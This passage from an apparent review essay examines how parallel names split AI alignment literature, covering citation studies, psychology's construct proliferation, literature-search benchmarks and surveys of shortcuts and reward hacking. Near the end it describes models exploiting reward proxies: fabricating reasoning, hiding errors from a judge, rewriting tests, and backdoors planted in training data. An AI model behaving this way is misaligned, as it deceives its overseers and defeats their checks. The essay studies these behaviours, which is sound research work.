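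Gehrmann advises caution about the exact numbers because they depend on the keywords. He also doesn't estimate what the rate would be if papers cited the two literatures at random, so it is hard to say how low 10 per cent is. If a tenth of all the papers that a reward-model researcher might reasonably cite were about metrics, we would expect 10 per cent by chance. The much higher citation rate within the reward literature makes some separation likely, but doesn't show how large the separation is.

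He also describes the redundant terminology as a result of the separation between the fields, whereas the concern here is that different terms cause the separation. If he is right, a common vocabulary might do little for researchers who have other reasons not to read each other, such as attending different conferences. Reward-model papers mostly cite work from general machine-learning conferences rather than language conferences.

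Gehrmann also checked whether the neglected literature contained anything useful. Gureja and colleagues had published a benchmark on which reward models choose the better of two translations. They concluded that the harder cases call for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tested any metric designed for translation. Gehrmann tested one, CometKiwi, which was three years old and tiny by current standards. On translations from English into Chinese it scored 86, while the two best models from the benchmark scored 80 and 79. From English into German it scored 68, while they scored 61 and 69. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59 in both language pairs, where the best scores were 71 and 77.

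So for at least one kind of translation, a tool that already existed was better than anything in the benchmark. This is a good candidate for missed prior work, and unlike a missing citation, it comes with an estimate of how much the omission mattered. It does not establish that Gureja's group had never heard of such metrics, or that the words "reward model" and "metric" kept the group from using them.

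### How quickly papers stop citing older work

An older paper can disappear from reference lists because of its age alone, whatever term it uses for its subject. This happens fast in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, analysed about 71,500 NLP papers and found that 62 per cent of the works those papers cited were from the previous five years and only 17 per cent were more than ten years old. The typical age of a cited paper rose between 1990 and 2014, then began to fall.

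Other parts of AI show the same trend. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of a reference fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years in NLP and from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning. In one branch of mathematics, it rose from 14.9 to 17.2 years.

Researchers disagree about whether this is neglect. Nguyen and Eger think it is a natural result of a fast-moving field, where knowledge soon goes out of date. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, sampled papers from 20 fields and found that the share of citations to work more than ten years old had dropped in many of them. In NLP the share was down 12.8 per cent from its peak, and in machine learning it was down 5.5 per cent. They argue that growth in the number of papers does not explain the decline, since the decline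 remains after they adjust for that growth.

Their adjustment is a weak test, however. It divides the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, so the result would fall in a growing field even if authors' habits never changed. The argument needs a random-mixing baseline like the one in the cross-citation ratio. In a field whose output doubles every year, about half of all existing papers are from the latest year, so someone who picked references at random would cite mostly new work. NLP submissions in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold in nine years.

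Researchers may also face some pressure to leave out old papers. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers gave higher marks for empirical novelty to papers with a larger share of recent references. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded AI papers cited increasingly recent work between 2018 and 2022. This trend is relevant here because company laboratories produce a good deal of alignment research.

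Names for alignment problems can change within two or three years, as "objective robustness" did, so a paper that uses an old name is often also old enough that AI researchers seldom cite it. If a 2026 paper on goal misgeneralization leaves out the 2019 work on causal confusion, the age of that work may explain the omission as well as its name does. Age may also explain part of Gehrmann's result. In 2025 the average reference was 3.6 years old in reward-model papers and 5.0 in metrics papers. The number of papers mentioning evaluation metrics had also fallen since 2023, so reward-model researchers who wanted recent work had fewer metrics papers to choose from.

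### Counting constructs in psychology

Psychologists have counted the names in their field on a larger scale than anyone in alignment has needed to. They call the things they try to measure, such as self-esteem or job satisfaction, constructs. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two American Psychological Association databases that have tracked constructs and measures for 30 years. They found that researchers publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and use most of the measures very few times. They saw no movement towards a common set, and if anything the field was becoming more fragmented.

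That last finding is less secure than the others. Four members of the team had published an earlier analysis, *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023), which scored fragmentation from 0 per cent, when a few measures dominate, to 100 per cent, when researchers use all measures equally often. They first reported that the literature was becoming more fragmented. They then found a mistake in how they had scaled the scores, and *Author Correction* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2024) changed this to "fairly consistently fragmented". The trend evidently depends on the details of the calculation, but neither version shows the literature converging.

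These counts of names and tests don't measure duplication, because a new construct may be a real discovery. Finding duplicates requires comparing what the constructs contain. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) does this for a public collection of personality questionnaires, which has 4,452 statements, such as "I enjoy thinking about things", grouped into 459 scales with 277 different labels.

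They used a language model to turn each statement and each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They represented a scale's content by averaging the embeddings of its statements. They could then compare any two scales by label and by content. A pair with different labels but nearly the same content may be a case of the jangle fallacy, and a pair with similar labels but different content may be a case of the jingle fallacy.

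The result depends on the cutoffs used to classify measures as similar or different. Wulff and Mata reasoned that personality has at least five distinct constructs and assumed that it has no more than 100. If there were 100 equally common constructs, about one pair of measures in 100 would measure the same thing, so they treated the most similar 1 per cent of pairs as identical. If there were only five, four pairs in five would measure different things, so they treated the least similar 80 per cent as distinct. They call this rule arbitrary but principled.

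It produced 504 candidates, of which 164 were jangle and 340 jingle. The 459 scales form 105,111 pairs, so jangle candidates are rare overall. But among the thousand or so pairs with nearly identical content, about one in six has clearly different labels. One such pair is a "happiness" scale from one questionnaire, which includes "feel comfortable with myself", and a "forcefulness" scale from another, which includes "am very pleased with myself".

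The scales in a jangle pair shared 3.8 statements on average, and only seven pairs shared none. This makes the finding more believable. *What are we really measuring?* warns that statements can look alike because of their wording and not because they capture the same psychology, and an embedding could rate such statements as similar. But when two scales contain several of the same statements, there is little doubt that they overlap.

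Wulff and Mata also regrouped the scales under fewer labels. With 68 labels instead of 277, the number of jangle candidates fell from 164 to 13, but 215 jingle candidates remained. With 150 labels, there were 18 jangle and 136 jingle candidates. Merging labels removes false differences between scales, but merging too many puts unlike things under one name, as may already have happened with "reward hacking".

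### The defence of proliferation

Some psychologists don't think the growth in measures is a problem. Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) wrote *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* in response to a proposal by Elson and colleagues that journals should require evidence that a new measure is not redundant. They argue that a test often has to change to suit a different language, culture or age group, and that researchers with different theories of psychopathy need different tests of it. They also argue that a finding is more trustworthy if it holds across several tests than if it depends on a single questionnaire. Their best example is general mental ability, which has an unusually large number of tests. The close agreement between these tests is a main reason for believing that they measure something real.

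Iliescu and colleagues accept that people should avoid unjustified variation, but they think it is hard to tell when variation is unjustified. Like Elson and colleagues, they also support an open repository of measures.

This argument is a good defence of having many tests, but it only partly supports having many names. Psychologists can use a dozen tests of mental ability and still agree on a name for what they measure. In alignment, the coin game, the cheese maze and the keys and chests are different tests of goal misgeneralization, and the variety helps because readers know that the results concern the same phenomenon. The psychopathy example does support separate names where theories differ, as with "mesa-optimizer" and "goal misgeneralization".

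Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, in *Read My Lips*, take a position in between. They want a temporary moratorium on new constructs in work psychology, where the number of constructs has more than doubled since 2013. But they say that proliferation is useful when a subject is new, and harmful later if nobody combines the constructs. Personality researchers once studied "dependability", "prudence", "will to achieve" and several other traits before combining them as "conscientiousness". The early variety helped them find out which traits belonged together.

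Most of the names in the two case histories are about ten years old or less, so alignment may still be at the stage where some variety is useful. It also has far fewer names, roughly ten for reward exploitation compared with thousands of new constructs a year in psychology. Psychology's level of fragmentation is therefore a poor estimate for alignment. The incentive to coin terms is more likely to apply to alignment too, and Bowling and colleagues add that showing that a colleague's construct is redundant brings few rewards and some professional risk.

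Psychology's methods would need adapting for alignment research, because alignment terms do not come with questionnaire statements. Wulff and Mata's approach would have to compare definitions or descriptions of experiments instead, and these can be worded similarly but differ in an important way, such as whether the training reward was correct.

It may be more useful to look for duplicates in test results than in definitions. Bowling and colleagues think that researchers seldom introduce a construct whose definition plainly repeats an existing one, because they are good at drawing verbal distinctions. Redundancy usually shows up only in data, when two supposedly different scales give nearly the same results for the same people. Alignment researchers could run the tests for two named failures on the same trained systems and see how often both tests pick out the same ones. Shihab and colleagues'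 separate detectors for six kinds of reward hacking would be a convenient place to start. If two detectors almost always flagged the same training episodes, that would be evidence that their categories are one problem under two names, even if the definitions differ.

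## What search experiments show

Search experiments test more directly than citation counts which papers researchers could have found, because the experimenters know, at least roughly, what a good search would return. Citation counts can show only which papers researchers connected.

### How often two people choose the same word

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) provides the best-known evidence on how often newcomers to a computer system would guess the word its designer had chosen for something. In each of five domains, including computer commands, recipes and second-hand goods, two people favoured the same word for the same thing with a probability below 0.20. A system that recognized only one designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time in many common situations.

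The group had described much of this work in 1983, in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*. They asked 48 secretarial and high-school students to tell a typist how to make corrections marked on a page, and 337 university students to describe 50 common things so that someone else could guess them. Thirty homemakers put items from a swap-and-sale list into categories, and 24 cooks supplied keywords for 188 recipes.

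The researchers took one word or short phrase from each answer and calculated the chance that two people's choices for the same thing would match. If a share pᵢ of people choose word i, that chance is

Σ pᵢ², summed over all the words people chose.

Suppose half of a group says "delete", 30 per cent say "remove" and 20 per cent say "omit". The chance that two members choose the same word is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. In the experiments the chance was much lower, at 0.07 for the basic editing operations, 0.12 for the common things, 0.14 for the sale items and 0.18 for the recipes. Even a student who described the same kind of correction twice used the same verb only about a third of the time.

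Expert cooks writing for other experts matched each other with a probability of 0.11, compared with 0.32 for novices writing for novices. Each subgroup had only four cooks, so the gap may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that specialists naturally settle on one word.

The group then calculated how well other designs would do. Choosing the most popular word for each thing, instead of one person's word, roughly doubled the success rate, to between 15 and 36 per cent. Storing the three most popular words raised it to between 37 and 67 per cent. The best strategy in the 1987 paper, unlimited aliasing, improved success several-fold by having the system accept every word people use.

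These failure rates do not carry over directly to research papers. The people in the experiments had no convention to follow. A researcher who has read one paper on reward hacking knows at least one accepted term, and a paper contains thousands of words, so it may also mention another name. But someone checking whether an experiment is new needs all the relevant papers, whereas a cook usually wants one recipe. Technical names also vary more between communities than between individuals, so a searcher who doesn't know a community's term may miss nearly everything it has written.

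Evidence from trained searchers applies more directly to research papers. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, cites a 1988 study by Saracevic and Kantor in which pairs of experienced searchers worked on identical questions. They wrote the same query in only 1.5 per cent of 800 comparisons, and in more than half, a quarter or less of their terms overlapped. Bates also ran four AltaVista searches about free speech online, using pairs of terms such as "First Amendment" with "Web" and "intellectual freedom" with "Net". The four lists of ten results had no entry in common. The test was small, and the lists might have overlapped beyond the first ten results, though few people look that far.

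Searchers are also poor at judging how much they have missed. *Improving the retrieval of information from external sources* (Dumais, 1991) describes a study by Blair and Maron in which two lawyers, helped by an expert, searched 40,000 documents for evidence in a case. The researchers told them to continue until they thought they had found 75 per cent of the relevant documents. When they stopped, they had found 20 per cent of those known to be relevant. Differences in wording were probably only part of the reason, but the lawyers' misplaced confidence shows that a search can return many results and still be incomplete.

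### What each extra name adds

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 100 papers deal with one phenomenon and each uses exactly one of four names. The most common name appears in 55 papers and the others in 20, 15 and 10. A search for any of these names also returns some papers about other topics.

| Names searched | Relevant papers found | All results | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55 | 70 | 55% | 79% |
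| Two | 75 | 150 | 75% | 50% |
| Three | 90 | 225 | 90% | 40% |
| Four | 100 | 500 | 100% | 20% |

The searcher checks 70 results to find the first 55 papers and 275 more to find the last ten. Someone who wants an introduction to the subject can reasonably stop after searching one name, but anyone about to write that no previous work exists should try all four.

The order in which a newcomer learns the names also matters. Someone who learned the rarest name first would start with a recall of 10 per cent instead of 55 per cent. Extra searches add less when papers mention more than one name. If 12 of the 20 papers with the second name also contained the first, the first search would find 67 papers and the second would add only eight.

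Precision falls sharply in the last row because the fourth name is ambiguous, as "Goodhart's law" would be for someone interested only in reinforcement learning. Some extra names reduce precision much less. In the Bell Laboratories data, rarer words had a slight tendency to be more specific than common ones. "Objective robustness" is an unusual phrase, so searching for it would probably add few irrelevant papers. For an ambiguous name, the searcher can require a second phrase such as "reinforcement learning", but may miss papers that never use that phrase.

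### Estimating what two searches missed

In a real search, nobody knows that the total is 100. One way to estimate it is to borrow a method biologists use to count fish, which compares two catches and asks how many fish appear in both. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ relevant papers, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers, another finds 40, and 24 papers appear in both. The second search found 24 of the first search's 60 papers, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of the whole literature, there are 100 relevant papers in total, which is what the formula gives. Together the searches found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different papers, so about 24 of the estimated 100 are still missing.

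This works only if a paper's appearance in one search doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. Parallel names can break that condition. Suppose the searches use different names for the phenomenon, and authors who use one name tend to avoid the other. The searches might again find 60 and 40 papers but have only eight in common. The formula would then give an estimate of 300 papers, even if the literature contained only 100 and the searcher had already found 92 of them. If no paper used both names, the formula would divide by zero.

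The opposite error, underestimating how many papers exist, is more dangerous because it encourages people to stop searching too early. Two similar searches of the same database tend to return the same well-known papers. If 36 papers appeared in both lists, the estimated total would be about 67. The searcher would have 64 papers and think only three were missing, when 36 actually were.

Comparing two kinds of search is therefore better than comparing searches for two names. A searcher could pool the results for all the known names and compare them with a reading list that an expert compiled without those searches. The estimate would still be rough, since experts also tend to remember well-known papers, but differences in naming would distort it less.

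### Four ways to meet an unfamiliar name

Consider a researcher who knows only the term "goal misgeneralization" and needs a paper that says "objective robustness failure" throughout.

Keyword search finds a paper only if the researcher's term appears in the text the database covers, which in many databases is only the title and abstract. Authors can help by listing other names as keywords, as Langosco and colleagues did. Spelling can also matter, since British authors may write "misgeneralisation".

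**Embedding search** compares meanings instead of words, using the same kind of number lists that Wulff and Mata used to compare questionnaires. Dumais describes a forerunner called latent semantic indexing, which builds a large table of how often each word occurs in each document, then compresses it to about 100 dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, so a document can match a query without sharing any words with it. In tests on five small collections, the method performed about 20 per cent better than word matching on average, with improvements ranging from zero to 30 per cent.

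A modern embedding would probably place the two kinds of paper near each other, because both discuss trained agents, new environments and wrong goals. It might also place papers about flawed rewards nearby, and the reader would still have to separate those out.

**Citation chaining** means following a paper's references and the later papers that cite it, so it works even when papers use different terms. One paper that cites work under both names is enough to connect the two literatures, as Tien and colleagues' paper does for causal confusion and goal misgeneralization. The method fails if nobody has made the connection, or if the only link is a forum post that the database does not include.

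**AI research agents** combine the other methods. A language model writes queries, reads the results, tries different words and decides which papers' citations to follow. It may have learned in training that two names are related, and it can pick up new names from the papers it finds. But it can also spend its whole search in the wrong literature, because following citations from an irrelevant paper mostly leads to more irrelevant papers.

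### What recent benchmarks measure

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tested how much citation chaining adds to keyword search. They took 250 computer-science papers from June 2025 and tried to recover each paper's references. A language model read each paper and wrote keyword queries for three scholarly databases. A fuller version of the search also added the papers cited in those results, then the papers cited in the added ones, and ranked everything by relevance. Keyword search alone never recovered more than about 15 per cent of the references, however long the list of results. The fuller version recovered more than 80 per cent, but only when the first 10,000 results were counted.

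A person would look at far fewer results. The best version found 22 per cent of the references in the first 100 results and 52 per cent in the first 1,000, but only about one in 50 of those 1,000 was a paper the authors had cited. Chaining finds many of the right papers, but a person or a program still has to pick them out from the rest.

Reference lists are also a poor measure of the effect of parallel names. If authors missed a relevant paper because it used another name, the paper is absent from their list, so a search program scored against that list loses nothing by missing the paper and is marked down for finding it. Sahu and colleagues found other signs that the lists are imperfect. A language model judged 51 per cent of the cited papers at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 per cent of the papers chosen by the best ranking methods. Authors were also about 2.5 times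 as likely as those methods to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. A low relevance score does not mean a citation was a mistake, because authors have good reasons to cite some off-topic papers, such as the source of their software.

In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that does not depend on one paper's references. For each of 1,111 questions, they used a language model to write ten rewordings, some with different terminology, and sent them to three search services. They then followed citations from the best results, because direct search may miss relevant papers that use different terminology. Language models judged which candidates answered the question, but they saw only titles and abstracts, so they could miss a paper whose relevance appears only in its body. Three human experts checked a sample and agreed that 86 per cent of the accepted papers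 were strict matches.

*TaxoBench (2026)* compares agents' results with the papers that experts cited in their surveys. The table shows the recall of different systems on the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Search system | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | Keyword search, first 1,000 results | 1.9% |
| Sahu and colleagues | Citation chaining and ranking, first 1,000 results | 51.9% |
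| *ScholarQuest*, 1,111 questions | Google Scholar | 9.6% |
| *ScholarQuest*, 1,111 questions | Embedding search | 29.3% |
| *ScholarQuest*, 1,111 questions | PaperScout, an AI agent | 35.2% |
| *ScholarQuest*, 100 human-reviewed questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% |
| *ScholarQuest*, 100 human-reviewed questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.8% |
| *TaxoBench* | o3, the best of seven agents | 20.9% |
| *TaxoBench* | Best of three newer agents | 25.1% |

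The benchmarks use different questions and different standards of relevance, so one agent's 65 per cent recall can't be compared directly with another agent's 21 per cent on a different benchmark. The figure for Google Scholar is probably lower than a patient person would achieve with it, because many of the questions combine several conditions. Keyword search handles such questions badly, and a person would break them into shorter searches.

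The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, tried many combinations of keywords in short queries, which averaged three words compared with five for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each search turned up 17 new candidates on average, compared with seven for Gemini. Pan, Cheng and colleagues suggest that this helps explain its higher recall. Librarians have long varied their search terms by hand. Bates describes professional searchers who kept long lists of alternative terms, known as "hedges", for topics they searched often.

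Agents have particular trouble with exclusions. When a question set limits on what to include, GPT-5.6-Sol's recall was only 40.5 per cent. One question asked for work on remote but not local replication. The three agents tested searched for the excluded topic and found none of the eight relevant papers. Questions about near-synonyms often take this form. For example, a researcher may want cases where a system pursued the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. An agent that ignores the condition about the reward will return papers on reward hacking.

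A researcher who has noticed a new failure may not know any name for it. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation by giving agents a research problem with the solution removed and asking them to find earlier work that would help. Across 476 problems, the best agent scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1, where scores are higher when relevant papers appear near the top of the first ten results. Agents were better at finding one useful paper than at assembling a set. One paper may still be enough if its references contain the name the researcher was missing.

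None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of names. A low score can result from different terminology, vague questions, poor ranking or a search that stopped too early. A direct test would keep the question and the set of relevant papers fixed and change only the name. For example, an agent could search for "goal misgeneralization" in one run and "objective robustness failures" in another. The difference in recall would show how much the results depend on knowing the right term.

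### Can AI systems recognize an old idea in new words?

Finding an earlier paper is useful only if the reader recognizes that it describes the same thing. Programs that generate research ideas have to find earlier papers and recognize the overlap, because they check whether each idea is new before using computing time on it.

Early automated checks for novelty did badly. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), by Beel and colleagues, examined a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. To judge whether an idea was new, the system could send up to ten queries to the search engine Semantic Scholar and read up to ten results from each. It labelled all 12 ideas as new, including the two it had started from, although some were well documented. Beel's group thinks this probably happened because the system matched keywords instead of combining what it read. The test shows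 that the check can fail, but 12 ideas from one field are too few to estimate how often.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated proposals and papers were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The experts gave 36 per cent of the documents one of the two highest similarity scores, meaning that the method either corresponded directly to earlier work or borrowed substantially from it. For 24 per cent of the documents, the earlier work's authors confirmed this. Documents with the highest score had passed an automated check that searched Semantic Scholar and compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers. The check normally rejected only about 1 per cent of proposals.

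The instruction to look for plagiarism may have made the experts stricter, but they also had limited time and could have missed sources. All 50 documents came from AI systems, so the study cannot show whether human researchers repeat earlier ideas less often.

A novelty check can fail because the search misses the earlier paper or because the checker doesn't recognize the match. According to *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), keyword search alone returned, on average, fewer than two of the ten papers that a fuller search ranked highest. But the models in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) received the related work with each idea and still avoided calling ideas "not novel", a problem that better search would not have fixed.

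Recognition has since improved a great deal, at least when a system works from a short list. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways. The mildest disguise changed little more than the voice. The strongest started from a different theory, rearranged the work and replaced exact numbers with general statements. At most 2 per cent of the six-word sequences in a disguise could match the original.

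Their program, ClaimNov, breaks a proposal into a few claims about its problem, method, resources or results. It compares each claim with similar claims from earlier papers, rates from 1 to 5 how fully they cover it, and passes the evidence to a stronger model for a verdict. It rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers and identified the right source for 366 of them, but rejected only 1.5 per cent of 400 ideas that researchers went on to develop. Among the older checks the group tested, those that caught the most copies also rejected the most new ideas.

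The result is encouraging for parallel names, because the strongest disguises do much more than replace one term with another. But ClaimNov only had to find the original in a pool with at most 19 other papers, not in a large database. The same language model also wrote the disguises and gave the final verdicts, which may have made the task easier.

Simple methods can recognize a rewording when the original is available for comparison. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics (2026)* reports that comparing words or embeddings detected copies and paraphrases reliably and with little computation, and often did better than systems built on language models. The hardest test was subsumption, where one idea falls within another. Subsumption is common among alignment terms. For instance, the copycat problem is a narrower form of causal confusion, so a checker needs to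 detect the overlap without treating the two as identical.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), however, found that judgements of novelty were highly unstable when the model, the prompt, the format of the ideas or the judge's ability to look up related work changed. A good result from one carefully designed checker is therefore no reason to trust another model's judgement of novelty.

If a system had a 65 per cent chance of finding the crucial earlier paper and a 97 per cent chance of recognizing it once found, it would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and nearly all its failures would happen during the search. These rates come from different experiments, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that the main difficulty has moved from recognizing a familiar idea to finding it.

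Liu and colleagues also collected material that could help measure missed prior work. They searched conference reviews for cases where a reviewer said an earlier paper had already established one of a new paper's contributions, and kept 160 usable pairs of papers. Reviewers can be wrong, but someone could read the pairs and count how many describe the same idea under different names.

### Have better tools reduced the cost?

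Search agents have probably made it easier to find relevant papers. An agent that tries many keywords and follows citations is more likely to find a paper that uses an unfamiliar term than a person who types one term into a search box, and it takes less of the researcher's time. But no before-and-after measurement of this exists, and the best agent in ScholarQuest still missed about a third of the relevant papers. Newer models may already do better.

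The benefit is less certain for alignment than for computer science as a whole. The evaluations by Sahu and colleagues and by Pan, Cheng and colleagues covered only arXiv papers, so a high score on either benchmark does not show that an agent would find the forum posts where "2-D robustness" or "objective robustness" first appeared. Better tools also do not help researchers who never suspect that earlier work exists and so do not search for it.

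The number of papers to search is also growing. Pan, Cheng and colleagues counted 30,681 papers submitted to arXiv in 2000 and 284,162 in 2025. When arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in October 2026, it reported 40,363 submissions for September, roughly twice the monthly number two years earlier. If a literature doubles from 100 papers to 200 and recall stays at 65 per cent, the number of missed papers also doubles, from 35 to 70.

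### A search procedure

The experiments support a routine that combines several methods, since each can find papers that the others miss.

1. Collect the names before searching for papers. Recent surveys are a good place to start, followed by the titles in the reference lists of two or three papers from different research groups. Then describe the phenomenon to an AI agent without naming it, for example as "a trained agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal", and note the terms in the papers it returns.

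2. Search for each name separately, including older names and spelling variants. Separate searches show which names bring in new papers and which mostly bring in irrelevant ones. Add a second phrase only to the ambiguous names.

3. Follow citations in both directions from at least one important paper under each name. Starting only from papers that share a name may keep the search within one community. Look for retitled versions as well, because a database may have divided their citations.

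4. Search the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, the two websites where many alignment researchers post, and browse their topic tags. Read the comments on relevant posts, since readers often use them to point out earlier work.

5. Add any new names to the list and repeat the searches until they turn up little that is relevant. The overlap between two different kinds of search can give a rough idea of how much is missing, but a low estimate is not a reason to stop if both searches relied on the same names.

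6. Record the names, databases and dates, and publish them with any claim that no earlier work exists. A later reader can then see that the authors searched for "goal misgeneralization" but not "objective robustness", and can run the missing search in a few minutes.

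## What surveys, catalogues and glossaries do

A good survey saves its readers much of this searching. A reconnecting survey is a review written partly to show that literatures under different names study the same or closely related things. Such a survey suggests that its authors found the literature divided, but this is fairly weak evidence, because a survey seems more worthwhile if the field looks fragmented. A survey's usefulness depends on how its authors looked for papers and whether they explain how the names are related or only list them.

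### One definition for shortcuts, Clever Hans and confounders

The most thorough attempt in machine learning to rejoin a split literature is *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024). It covers systems that rely on the wrong cue, a problem researchers call shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces. The survey's main example is a program that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs but learns to rely on the background, because waterbirds usually appear in front of water.

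The definition starts from the features in the data, such as the colour of a wing or the presence of water. For any task, people intend the system to use some of the input features, which make up the set F_relevant. A correlation between an input feature fᵢ and the answer is spurious if

fᵢ ∉ F_relevant,

which means that fᵢ is not one of the features the system is supposed to use. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The same feature can be relevant to one task and spurious for another. If people wanted to classify the birds by habitat, the background would be the right thing to look at.

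A cue can be misleading however strongly it correlates with the answer. Steinmann's group criticizes an earlier definition for leaving out misleading cues that match the answer perfectly in the training data, such as the end of the level in the coin game.

This survey explains how the four terms are related. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut is a model's use of it. Clever Hans behaviour is another name for a shortcut. A confounder, as causal researchers use the term, is something that causes both the cue and the answer. In the bird example, the confounder is the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and its class.

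However, many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself, here the background. The word can therefore refer either to a feature the program should use or to one it should ignore. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning and using "shortcut" for the other. Readers of a glossary that only listed the words as synonyms would miss this problem.

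The survey sorts methods by whether they detect shortcuts or reduce a model's reliance on them. Researchers can detect shortcuts by looking at what a model learns most easily, altering its inputs, examining explanations of its decisions or analysing causes. They can reduce reliance on shortcuts by changing the data, the model and its training, or the way people use the finished model. The survey also connects shortcuts to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a small mark in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever it sees the mark. Under the definition, this is a deliberately planted spurious correlation, so methods for finding backdoors may also find accidental shortcuts.

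The best evidence of a split is a table of seven earlier surveys, of which five cover work on "shortcuts", one covers "spurious correlations" and one covers "confounders". Steinmann's group also says that researchers using different terms often develop methods in isolation and rarely compare them. That is plausible, but the group gives no count. It also mentions other obstacles to comparison, such as methods that assume different things about the data and researchers who use the same datasets in different ways. Some of the comparisons might be missing even if everybody used the same term.

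The survey's taxonomy does not include goal misgeneralization. The survey cites the coin paper by Langosco's group once, in a list of studies showing that shortcuts also occur in reinforcement learning. It does not cite Shah's paper on goal misgeneralization, de Haan's on causal confusion or D'Amour's on underspecification. None of the 29 datasets it lists involves training an agent to act. It describes no search procedure, so readers cannot tell whether this work was deliberately left out or missed.

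Alignment researchers could still use the survey's distinction between "perfect" and "soft" shortcuts. A perfect shortcut occurs in every example of one class and in no other class, while a soft one has a looser connection to the class. By analogy, the original coin levels contain a perfect shortcut, and moving the coin in 2 per cent of them makes it soft. Some methods work by giving extra weight to the examples where the shortcut fails, so they cannot help with the original coin levels, which contain no such examples.

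### Two surveys of alignment failures

Ji, Qiu and colleagues survey the whole field in *AI Alignment* (2023, since revised). They place most alignment failures under either reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. They also relate several other terms to reward hacking, partly in footnotes. For example, they mention "reward misidentification" as similar to reward misspecification, which helps readers find the work of Tien's group. However, their hierarchy conflicts with those of other authors.

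They also discuss a case that is hard to classify, in which a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gives harmful details. If the people who rated its answers in training would have marked such an answer down, this looks like goal misgeneralization. If the raters were encouraged to reward helpfulness and gave such answers high marks, it is reward hacking. As with the hospital robot, the classification depends on what the training rewarded. This example is more useful than two separate definitions because it shows the reader what evidence to look for.

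The survey by Ji's group discusses goal misgeneralization in a chapter on distribution shift, alongside methods that machine-learning researchers developed for robustness in general. One of these is adversarial training, which the survey describes as a way to widen the range of training data. In the shortcut survey, "adversarial training" mostly means training one network to hide the misleading feature from another. A reader of both surveys could wrongly assume that they recommend the same remedy.

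Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, go further in bringing terms together. They treat long-windedness, flattery, made-up reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit one "proxy gap". For a prompt x and an answer y, the gap is

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r* is what the developers really want and r̃ is the proxy reward. If an answer is worth 4 but the proxy gives it 9, the gap is −5. Reward hacking occurs when training makes a model produce more answers that score well on the proxy and fewer that are good.

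The survey attributes the gap to compression. Developers want many things from an answer, including truth, tact and safety, but training reduces them all to a single score. Very different answers can then get the same score. For example, a grader that checks only the final result can score a fabricated proof as highly as a valid one. Wang's group adds that strong training pushes models towards these weak points in the scoring, and that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other without removing them.

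The group then sorts exploits into four levels:

| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that usually go with a high score | Padding an answer |
| Representation | The evaluator's failure to check the reasoning | Inventing steps that lead to a correct result |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the judge | Hiding errors where the judge won't notice them |
| Environment | The tools and records used for oversight | Rewriting the tests |

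This kind of unification helps people who work on one behaviour find research on the others. A specialist in flattery might not think to read about fabricated proofs, but both can result from a score that leaves something out. The four levels also preserve some of the differences between behaviours. For example, reducing a reward model's bias toward long answers would not stop an agent from rewriting its tests.

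A survey can also obscure differences between terms. Wang's group says that other researchers discuss reward hacking under "synonymous or closely related concepts", and lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering. The group does not say which of these are synonyms and which are only related. Goal misgeneralization does not fit the group's own formula. In the coin game, the training reward was also the true reward, so the gap between them is zero whatever the agent does.

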